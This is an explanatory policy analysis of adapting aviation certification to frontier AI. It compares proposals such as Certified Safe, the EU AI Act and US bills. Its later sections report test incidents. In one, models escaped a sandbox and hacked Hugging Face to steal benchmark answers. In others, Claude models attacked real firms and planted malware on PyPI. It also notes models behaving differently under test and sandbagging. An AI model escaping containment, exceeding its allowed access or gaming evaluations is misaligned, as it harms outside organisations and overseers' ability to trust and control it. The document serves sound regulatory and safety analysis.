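| Before training | The developer forecasts the model's capabilities and arranges safety and security | A training authorisation |
| Training | The regulator monitors training, and both sides plan the tests | A certification basis, a certification plan and the final model |
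| Compliance | The developer tests the model, and the regulator checks the evidence | A model deployment card and instructions for continued safety |
| After deployment | The developer repeats tests and reports incidents | Nothing further, but the regulator can suspend or revoke the certificate |

### Which models need a certificate

A model would enter the process if its developer planned to train it with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The proposal uses computing power as the threshold because it is closely related to risk, developers can estimate it in advance, and regulators can verify it. No model had passed the threshold when the proposal appeared, so the process would have applied only to later models.

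The regulator could also cover a smaller model with "unique or novel features", such as a new architecture, a new type of input or unusually advanced projected capabilities. Novelty could then decide whether a model needs a certificate at all, whereas in aviation every airliner needs a type certificate and novelty only adds requirements. The weakness is that the regulator would have to notice the novel feature in a project below the threshold, with little information beyond the developer's early account of its plans.

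### Forecasts before training

An aircraft that exists only as drawings cannot hurt anyone, but the author wanted controls on AI models before training because someone could steal a finished model before its release. To get a training authorisation, the developer would submit five things:

- a full description of the model, its training data and its intended uses;
- a training schedule, including the number of operations in each stage;
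- forecasts of the model's performance at several checkpoints during training, with a tolerance range for each;
- safety measures strong enough for somewhat more advanced capabilities than it expects;
- proof that the data centres are secure enough for a model of that value.

A board of regulators and independent machine learning experts would review the application. The board would examine the forecasts most closely, because these determine how much safety and security the project needs.

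A developer might predict that, halfway through training, its model will answer 50–60% of the questions on a virology test correctly. If the model scores 75%, the developer has to revise its forecasts for the rest of training. The regulator can then demand better security, or pause training if it would not have authorised the project based on the revised forecasts. This gives the developer a reason to forecast accurately, since forecasting too high means paying for unnecessary security and forecasting too low risks a pause.

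The forecasts would rely partly on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's general performance to the computing power and data used in training. According to the proposal, these methods may miss a sudden new ability. They would therefore work best for abilities that regulators already know to test for, but the checkpoints would let the regulator look for unexpected ones several times before release.

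### Three tests for a requirement

Under the proposal, the regulator and developer would write two documents during training. The regulator would lead on the certification basis, and the developer would lead on the plan for proving that the model meets each requirement. Every requirement would have to pass three tests.

Each requirement should be demonstrable, which means that a reliable experiment for testing it exists or soon will. Compliant models should nearly always pass the test, and non-compliant ones should nearly always fail it. Both error rates matter more as the number of requirements grows. If a certification basis has 50 requirements and a compliant model has an independent 95% chance of passing each test, it will pass all 50 only about 8% of the time. If the chance is 99.9% per test, it will pass all 50 about 95% of the time.

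A requirement should also be specific, and preferably numerical. The paper's example is a sufficiently low rate of harmful answers on a test of social bias.

Finally, the list as a whole should be comprehensive enough that a model meeting every item is ready for release without further assumptions. To draw it up, the regulator would work through the ways a model could cause harm, and could invite public comment and commission studies of new risks.

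Meeting one of the last two tests can make it harder to meet the other. The author warns that highly specific requirements can miss important hazards while giving an "illusion of safety assurance", and suggests starting with broader principles while regulators are inexperienced. The most important of the Boeing 787's battery conditions was broad enough to cover the hazard, but compliance was hard to demonstrate.

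### Where special conditions enter

*Certified Safe* assumes that a federal code would eventually contain general requirements for all foreseeable models, with categories for different uses. A model available only to a developer's trusted employees might face fewer rules on bias than a public chatbot. The regulator would add special conditions for anything the code did not cover, as the FAA did for the Airbus A380. By 2024, the A380's certification basis included 32 special conditions.

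In the author's example for AI, evaluators learn during training that a model will be able to navigate the internet by itself. The regulator might then require the model to obey robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages of a website automated visitors may open. The developer would have to design a new experiment to prove that the model reliably obeys it.

The FAA can issue special conditions only when an aircraft has a novel or unusual design feature, whereas the internet condition would follow from something the model turned out to be able to do. Basing requirements on abilities suits AI, since developers may not have designed the ability as a separate feature. It also makes the requirements less predictable. An aircraft manufacturer generally knows which standards apply from its application date, but a model developer might spend most of its training budget before learning all the requirements.

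*Certified Safe* also leaves out aviation's comparison with the safety of existing products. Its certification basis would instead have to give high confidence that the model was ready for its intended use, and the regulator would have to decide how much risk that standard allows.

### From tests to a deployment card

The developer would run the agreed tests, using techniques that bring out the model's most dangerous behaviour. The regulator would watch some of the tests, repeat a sample that it had not disclosed in advance, and add its own private tests. The regulator would have full access to the model, including its weights.

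Some requirements would be too broad to test with a single experiment. For these, the developer would write a structured argument that divides the overall claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. If the evidence fell short, the developer could provide more, change the model or narrow the intended use. Changing the model would be expensive because the developer would have to repeat a large sample of the earlier tests.

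A successful developer would receive a model deployment card listing the permitted uses. Any other deployment would be illegal. The card could also require outside monitoring, human oversight or a procedure for shutting the model down.

After release, the developer and regulator would retest the model with newer techniques, because better surrounding software can make an unchanged model more capable. The developer would report harmful incidents and near misses, and notify the regulator before retraining the model to correct a problem. The certificate would not need regular renewal.

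### The difficulties the author concedes

*Certified Safe* discusses thirteen challenges and rates five as "deep", meaning that the scheme needs significant further work to overcome them:

- stopping developers from deploying models without approval;
- writing a comprehensive list of requirements;
- proving that a model meets each one;
- keeping the computing threshold useful as technology improves;
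- avoiding delays that would cost the United States its lead in AI.

Unapproved deployment is hard to detect because models are easy to copy. A developer could certify one version and release another, or secretly use a model internally after training it. It could also train a model to appear less capable unless the user enters a password. The author compares this risk with Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which 11 million diesel vehicles had devices that reduced pollution during laboratory tests but not on the road. An employee told regulators the truth, and the author recommends strong protection for whistleblowers.

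The threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to build capable models with fewer resources. According to *Certified Safe*, by late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. A fixed threshold would miss a growing number of capable models, but lowering it could bring in more applications than the regulator could handle.

The author was less worried about illegal training runs, since large data centres are hard to hide. The author found it harder to judge whether developers would falsify test results, because outsiders can observe a flight test more easily than an experiment on a model.

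### What has changed since 2024

The proposal took its threshold from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order had also required owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity. *Certified Safe* relied partly on those reports when it rated illegal training as a "shallow" problem, so a new law would have to restore the reporting requirement or provide a substitute.

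The computing power used to train a model has also become a less reliable measure of its capability. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers when it used more computing power to work on a question. The same trained model can now perform considerably better or worse depending on how much computing power it uses to answer.

The pace of releases is also a problem. The author expected each developer to release a new generation every one to two years, and expected most small updates to need less scrutiny. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 between August and December 2025. A regulator would need a rule for deciding which updates require a new certificate, and aviation's experience with the 737 MAX suggests such a rule is hard to write.

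The proposal's aviation safety record is also out of date. It cited only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, but a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter killed 67 people near Washington in January 2025. The collision hardly affects the argument for type certification, because the airliner's design did not cause it.

Later proposals have borrowed the requirement for approval before release more than the individually written certification basis. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed to keep advanced AI systems off the market until they met federal safety criteria. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the Department of Energy would run the programme, which would include attempts to find a model's weaknesses and evaluations by outside organisations.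 The bill's text, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, presents the tests partly as a way to give Congress evidence for future regulation, so the government would be controlling market entry while still learning what to require.

### Powers over one model in December 2026

The EU already has legal powers over individual models. In the United States, the main proposals are three bills before Congress or in draft, and a draft that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated to lawmakers. None of the American proposals is law. The table compares their main features:

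| Measure | Who decides | Trigger | Standard or evidence | Power over one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A breach of duties, or serious concern about a systemic risk | Evaluations and, under a voluntary code, the developer's own risk limits | Can require changes, restrict the model or recall it |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | New regulator in the Commerce Department | A model that appears dangerous | Independent assessment, with no binding federal safety standards | Can block it |
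| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | The planned release of an advanced model | Independent assessment | Can approve or refuse release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Department | Planned internal or external deployment, or an emergency | Government safety standards and tests | Can impose standards and block deployment |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | A threshold for deaths, injuries or damage | Can block release or use |

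### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its capabilities, autonomy and number of users. A panel of independent scientists can prompt this by issuing an alert. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

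Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties are general, and the developer decides most of the details for its own model.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter have to consider four dangers in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They also look for other risks, set their own limits on acceptable risk, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report is like an aircraft maker's certification plan and test results combined, but the AI Office doesn't have to approve it before the model is released. Developers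 that don't follow the code have to show the European Commission that they comply in some other way.

The code allows a lighter assessment for a model that is at least as safe as one its developer has already assessed in full. This avoids repeating work for minor updates, but it relies on the developer's judgement that the new model is similar to the earlier one. A similar kind of judgement led Boeing to present MCAS as an extension of an existing function.

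The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began to apply in August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93, it can then ask the developer to:

- comply with its duties, such as those on documentation;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
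- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

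Binding commitments under Article 93 are the EU AI Act's closest equivalent to a special condition. They apply to one developer's model, address a particular hazard and leave the model on the market. But the Commission would normally use Article 93 after a model's release, because the Act largely exempts earlier research, testing and development. That makes it closer to an airworthiness directive, which applies to aircraft already in service. Article 93 also does not require a model to be novel before the Commission can act, or to be as safe as earlier models.

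The developer has a right to be heard and can ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. In aviation, a company can challenge an FAA order in a US court of appeals within 60 days.

### American practice before a federal law

The United States has no federal statute like the AI Act. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Practice seems to have become stricter since. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. It also reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety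 auditors.

Several states have their own laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Ziosi and colleagues examine the law's first year in *Trust but Verify* (2026). According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus on such safety frameworks is emerging among American states and foreign governments. Under this approach, the developer writes the requirements for its own models, and the state's main role is to enforce them.

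A compulsory review can also be weak if the reviewer has no power to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework in which a federal body would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If the evaluation missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The reviewer's influence would therefore depend on having enough staff to evaluate every model on time. American drug law once had a similar weakness. According to *Certified Safe*, a 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to refuse a new medicine, until Congress strengthened the agency's powers in 1962.

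### The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a broader draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. LawAI, a legal research group, opposed that draft as written but thought a similar bill could be an "excellent first step" if it overrode fewer state laws and gave the federal government stronger powers.

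The July version of the FRONTIER Act combined transparency requirements, independent audits and incident reports with an emergency power. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it mainly a "visibility bill", though one with serious means of enforcement. Supporters also valued its uniform national rules, which Representative Scott Peters contrasted with a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Congressman Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

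Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, have independent organisations assess models, and let the government block dangerous ones, but it would not set binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, the blocking power would be difficult to use in moderate cases. For example, an evaluator might find that a model needs better protection against misuse, but the regulator would have no federal standard for how good that protection must be.

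Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model. It too relies on independent organisations to verify safety. Of the American bills, it has the clearest equivalent of a type certificate, because developers would need permission even if nobody had identified a danger.

Approval alone is a yes-or-no decision. For MONITOR to work like aircraft certification, the regulator would also need to tell a developer early which requirements its model must meet, including any specific to that model. Otherwise the developer might learn of a requirement only when the regulator refuses a finished model. If the regulator could attach conditions to its approval, a licence would serve many of the same purposes as a certification basis and a deployment card.

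US courts can normally review an agency's final decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. They usually ask whether the agency acted arbitrarily or broke the law, and do not decide the technical question themselves. Unless Congress chose a different rule, a developer that the regulator turned down could expect this kind of review.

### The SAFE AI Act draft

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, followed by a discussion draft. It is the only one of the three congressional proposals with formal support from both parties. The act would include safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and due process (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stronger rules.

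The SAFE draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Internal use matters because a developer may rely on a powerful model for its own research long before releasing it to the public. *Certified Safe* treated secret internal use mainly as a way to evade the law, whereas the SAFE draft would make inspection before internal use routine.

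Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body, could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they use to develop models. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

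Among the American proposals, these powers come closest to special conditions. CAISI could let development continue under a substantive requirement, instead of choosing only between release and a ban. Companies would also have to specify the limits on growth themselves, much as an electric-engine maker proposes the length of its endurance test for the FAA to accept. The match is imperfect because these limits would govern how a company develops its models over time, not a single design.

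The emergency power to stop a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, or in July 2028 if that happened in January 2027. Until then, the government could halt a dangerous model but would lack most of the standards and routine tests that might make a halt unnecessary.

### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of an AI safety bill in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

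Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay them, but the payment could not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to report the risk within 72 hours after its assessment.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block the model, and make its own detailed case for doing so. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

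Evaluators would not need a licence, and the department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override several state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies" that Congress should adopt. A reasonable argument for involving a court is that an official who could block models at will could punish a company for political reasons. Hashim, though critical of the draft, notes that the administration had already targeted Anthropic. He also says the draft has good provisions on company security, failures to contain a model and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise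 its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The main difference from aviation is that Anthropic's draft would let a regulator set requirements for a single model when it poses an imminent danger, while the FAA sets special conditions when a design is novel. When the FAA wrote its conditions for the 787's batteries in 2007, nobody could have shown that they posed an imminent risk to more than 50 people. Under the draft, a regulator with an equally early concern could not set requirements for the specific model until it could persuade a judge that the danger was severe and imminent enough.

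### Emergency orders and informal conditions

Other American proposals in 2026 also focused on stopping models. A bipartisan bill introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would place a general duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

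A regulator needs the power to stop a model when the danger is immediate, but that power is poorly suited to smaller or uncertain hazards. Blocking a major model could be expensive for its developer and disrupt its users. A regulator that can only block a model may therefore tolerate a problem it would otherwise have corrected by writing a requirement.

A regulator that can refuse approval can also bargain privately, offering to approve a model if the developer adds a safeguard or limits who can use it. The result may be much like a special condition and would be quicker to arrange, but competitors and outside experts could not comment on it, and the next developer might not know about it. The FAA used its published conditions for magniX as a starting point for other electric engines. An AI regulator could build up common standards in the same way only if it wrote down what it required of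 each model and published at least the parts that were safe to release.

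## Which parts of the method carry over to frontier AI

An AI regulator could easily copy the form of a special condition. It could describe what is new about a model, explain why the existing rules do not cover it, and publish a requirement. But aviation's method also depends on an accepted level of safety, tests that engineers trust, and prototypes that can do little harm to the public before approval, and frontier AI mostly lacks these.

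### A baseline for equivalent safety

A special condition has to make a new aircraft design as safe as the general standards make familiar ones. Without general standards for frontier models, a regulator would need another baseline for judging a new model's safety.

The previous generation of models is the obvious baseline, since people already use them. Comparing a new model with them works for hazards that stay much the same from one model to the next, such as revealing a user's private data, but works poorly for new abilities. If earlier models could not break into a company's network and a new one can, the new model may fail a strict comparison even with good safeguards. The comparison could also preserve a level of risk that nobody decided was acceptable, because no aviation-style authority has certified the earlier models as safe enough.

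A regulator could instead ask how much a model adds to what people can already do. Guha and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, point out that search engines and public libraries also supply information relevant to biological weapons. This comparison avoids blaming a model for information anyone can look up, but it is less helpful for a model that carries out the work itself.

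An absolute limit would avoid the need for comparison. The FAA has used one for commercial space launches. According to *Certified Safe*, the calculated number of casualties from debris, toxic release and blast could not exceed 0.0001 per launch, or one casualty in 10,000 launches. Nobody can yet calculate most AI risks well enough to apply such a limit. *Certified Safe* mentions a looser standard, which requires reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, provided it is already below a clearly unacceptable level. A regulator could use that standard now, but would have to argue with each developer about what is practicable.

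These difficulties make frontier AI look more like a wholly new aircraft than a familiar one with a new feature. Even for eVTOL aircraft, EASA and the FAA could borrow much of the structure from the rules for small aeroplanes, but an AI regulator would have less to borrow. Guha and colleagues note that car crash tests imitate common accidents, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model may not know all its uses when creating it.

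The comparison between a new model and a new aircraft feature becomes better over time, because successive models from one developer have a lot in common. Once a regulator had criteria for one generation, it could use special conditions for whatever was new in the next. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers might also have to avoid large jumps in capability between generations. This would help because, as Downer argues about aviation, experience with an old product is more informative about a new one if the two are similar.

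### Recognising what is new

An aircraft manufacturer usually knows about a new feature because its engineers designed it, whereas a model developer may discover a new capability only by testing the finished model. Anderljung and colleagues therefore define frontier models by the dangerous capabilities they could have, and advise regulators to assume that the next generation of models may have such capabilities.

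One reply is that developers choose many of the features that make a capability dangerous. They decide whether a model keeps memory between tasks, how long it works without human approval, and whether it can run code, use the internet or spend money. A developer could declare these features early, as Boeing declared its lithium-ion batteries, and the regulator could write requirements before anyone knew exactly how capable the model was.

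An incident in July 2026 shows how far such declarations can be trusted. OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills (OpenAI, 2026). The test environment had no direct internet access, and the models could install software packages only through an internal server that fetched them.

The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to get out. They then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the benchmark. They used stolen credentials and more unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems and took test solutions from its production database.

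An accurate declaration of this test's features would have listed package installation and no internet access. That was the access OpenAI meant to allow, but the models obtained more. The declaration could still have been useful, because it might have led a regulator to ask how well the package server would withstand an attack by the models under test. A regulator can use declared features to decide where to look, but it also needs the power to add requirements when tests reveal an unexpected capability.

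Developers might also describe features in ways that avoid regulation. Guha and colleagues cite Nvidia, which responded to US export controls by designing slower chips that fell below the limit. An AI company could call a memory feature "personalisation", much as Boeing called MCAS an extension of speed trim. A definition based on effects would be harder to avoid. It could cover any system in which information from one task changes how the model performs later ones.

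### Experimental certificates and test environments

Aircraft have to fly before they are approved, so the FAA regulates test flights separately. It issues experimental certificates for purposes that include research and development and showing compliance with regulations, according to the eCFR's *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aircraft having experimental certificates* (2010) prohibits operators from carrying people or property for payment and requires them to keep the aircraft inside an assigned area until they have shown that certain conditions are met. The eCFR's *Flight test areas* allows test flights only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic.

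Regulators can therefore issue a type certificate at the end of development without leaving the public unprotected in the meantime. Most of the AI proposals focus on release, although *Certified Safe* and the SAFE AI Act draft would also apply earlier.

A regulator that acted only at release would have missed the Hugging Face incident, because the more capable model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. After the incident, the company deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access.

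OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, a model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of an outside organisation. The incidents affected three organisations, and the earliest ones dated from April.

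All six runs were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden information. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment, the instructions wrongly stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access.

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of data. It recognised in every run that the system was real but did not stop for that reason.
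- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. To do this, it first had to find an email provider and create an account. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model took and used.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped.

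More cases followed within a week. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute both disclosed cases on the same day. One AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, had faked identities to plant malware, and another had broken into a real website.

Requiring approval only before release comes too late for this hazard. But there is a good argument against requiring it before testing, since developers run these tests to find out what a model can do. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief based on the article by Guha and colleagues, warns that licensing could impede useful safety research.

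Experimental certificates are a possible compromise because they permit test flights but limit where and how they take place. An AI version could require a developer to check every route to the internet before a test, tell the model which systems it may attack, watch the test as it runs and be ready to stop it. Anthropic says checks of this kind could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. In its later technical report, OpenAI set out plans to confine its models more tightly, test its research infrastructure regularly and monitor the models' written reasoning, and a permit would make such measures mandatory.

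The comparison with aircraft is limited because open water keeps a prototype away from people even if its designers have misunderstood it, while a networked test environment is only as isolated as its software and settings make it. A physically disconnected computer would provide better separation but make some tests less realistic. Anthropic thinks the field needs to discuss how to weigh the loss of realism against the risk of internet access.

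Reporting rules can also leave out incidents that happen during testing. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger. However, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only of certain serious events, and only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's text was written before the incident became public, and it would apparently not have required OpenAI to report the incident.

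### What the tests can prove

AI developers can collect test evidence much more easily than aircraft manufacturers. They can copy a model to run thousands of tests at once, and cheaply repeat automated tests after each change. Anthropic could search more than 141,000 runs within days, which is more than the number of test flights any aircraft programme could make.

A developer needs many test runs to find harmful behavior this rare. Six harmful runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a set of 1,000 tests would have only about a 4% chance of including one, and a developer would need about 70,000 for a 95% chance. The true rate is uncertain, since four of the six runs came from the same exercise and all six depended on a mistake in the test environment. But an evaluator with a few hundred clean results could easily have missed the problem.

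Running more tests does not help if the test conditions differ from those in use. The Boeing 787's battery passed a test in an ungrounded case at a mild temperature. The AI incidents suggest three similar problems.

Unlike a battery, a model can behave differently when it thinks it is in a test. Mythos 5 considered whether its actions would be a real attack and wrote that a real attack would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the computers was in 2026. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. A test in a simulation can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it would be if it knew that its actions were real. A test can also make a model look safer than it is. *Certified Safe* cites an experiment in which a model deliberately deceived its evaluators.

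OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a benchmark. A high score obtained this way would have shown that they could steal solutions, not that they could solve the problems. The score could misrepresent their ability to solve the problems even if the testers had recorded every answer correctly.

Anthropic and OpenAI both ran these tests without some of the safeguards in their products, to measure what the models themselves could do. Anthropic says the missing safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI says in its technical report that its production safeguards would have detected the attack. Both claims are plausible, but a regulator would want separate tests with the safeguards on.

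The incidents also give some support to capability tests. The UK AI Security Institute had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long, multi-step attacks on practice networks, and OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that such abilities carry over to the real world. The tests on practice networks were therefore a useful warning of what the models could do, though they did not show whether a model would attack an outside company during another test.

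A regulator should probably require more evidence that a model will not do something dangerous than that it can. One successful demonstration is enough to show that it can, but showing that it will not requires large samples, realistic conditions and some reason to think the model would behave the same way in use. Most safety requirements involve claims about what a model will not do, so requirements that limit its access may be easier to verify than requirements about its intentions.

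### Whether the conditions can keep up

Boeing told the FAA about the 787's lithium-ion batteries in September 2004, and the FAA published the final special conditions 37 months later. AI models change much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and was already testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype in July 2026. A regulator that started work on a new feature of GPT-5 when the model was released, and moved at the FAA's pace, would finish in September 2028.

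Anthropic's tests changed almost as quickly. Anthropic began evaluating its models' hacking skills in February 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 40 exercises. Seventeen months later it was reporting on Mythos 5 and a newer research model, and had added benchmarks that test whether models can find previously unknown flaws. A condition that specified the original 40 exercises would soon have been out of date.

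The FAA's pace did little harm to the 787 programme, because the aircraft did not receive its type certificate until almost four years after the conditions were final. The FAA can also work faster when it can reuse existing text, as it did for ZeroAvia's engine and the modified Boeing 757. An AI regulator could attach a condition to a feature, such as long-term memory, apply it to every later model with that feature, and write new text only for new features.

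Updates would still be a problem. Guha and colleagues ask when an update is so large that the developer should have to apply again. They describe one answer from the US Food and Drug Administration. Under a "predetermined change control plan", the maker of an AI-based medical device describes certain future updates in its original application. The agency's approval then covers those updates, but not, for example, a change in the patient population.

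This could work for narrow changes to a frontier model, such as an update that corrects one kind of error. It would work less well for updates that improve the model's general abilities, because the developer could not describe all the effects in advance. Guha and colleagues doubt that the FDA's approach and timelines would suit frontier models.

Delay can also make users less safe, since many updates correct faults. If every correction needed prior approval, users would have to keep using the faulty version until it was approved. But faster review can mean relying on less evidence. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 2.8 years in 1986–1992 to 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018, and researchers cited by Guha and colleagues found that the agency may have saved some of that time by relying on less evidence. A sensible rule for AI might let developers make urgent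 corrections at once, as long as they retest the model afterwards and can restore the earlier version.

### Expertise and independence of the regulator

The FAA's Aircraft Certification Service employs more than 1,400 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. An AI regulator would struggle to recruit comparable staff. *Certified Safe* reports that about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, compared with about 9% of people with doctorates in general.

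One reply in the proposal is that few frontier models would be under review at any one time. Another is that academics could advise on particular projects. The regulator would also see test results from every developer, which no company can do. Over time, the regulator could build up a private collection of tests and learn which methods give misleading results.

But that advantage takes years to develop, and the first few models might be the hardest to judge. The FAA had decades of experience when it certified the 787, but it still relied mainly on Boeing's knowledge of lithium-ion batteries. An AI regulator would probably depend even more on the developers at first.

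Existing agencies have some relevant knowledge. The FDA, for example, had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024. Guha and colleagues worry that a single licensing body would either duplicate such agencies' work or fail to use their expertise. Model certification could avoid much of the overlap if it covered only hazards common to many uses, such as help with cyberattacks, and left medical accuracy to the FDA.

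A company can hire an outside organisation without getting an independent check. Irregular provided the test environment for Anthropic, and for about three months neither company noticed that the environment was connected to the internet. A regulator that relied on either company's description of the environment would have made the same mistake, so it would have needed to inspect the connection itself.

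After the incidents, OpenAI arranged an outside assessment by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Anthropic was discussing a review with METR that would include access to all its transcripts. OpenAI said the reviewers would publish the terms of their work, which would let outsiders judge how much the reviewers could see. But each company chose its own reviewers, whereas an aircraft manufacturer cannot choose a different authority to approve its design.

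A regulator's funding can also expose it to industry pressure. *Certified Safe* reports that company fees paid for $2.4 billion of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety in 2024. It suggests a similar arrangement for AI but warns that this could give the industry too much influence. Guha and colleagues consider licensing especially vulnerable to such influence. They cite research linking physicians' lobbying to a higher chance that a state will require health care licences, which can keep competitors out. The danger for frontier AI is that the largest developers would help write conditions that only they could afford to meet.

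### Incidents, grounding and public weights

When a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it faster than an airline can ground a fleet, by switching off access for every customer at once or replacing the model with an earlier version. The 787, by contrast, could not carry passengers again until engineers had fitted redesigned batteries in each aircraft.

Problems are harder to notice with frontier AI than with aircraft. A burning battery is visible, but the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the intrusions, and Anthropic found the incidents only when it went looking for them. A regulator that waited for complaints would therefore learn too little, and might have to require developers to search their records regularly.

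A regulator would need to know which model caused each incident. Guha and colleagues argue that a register of models would help officials tell when several reports concerned the same system. The register would have to include versions for models that change often. A legal duty to report incidents may not be enough to ensure that companies report them. Guha and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which almost 55% of the sample had broken federal reporting rules, despite possible penalties of thousands of dollars a day.

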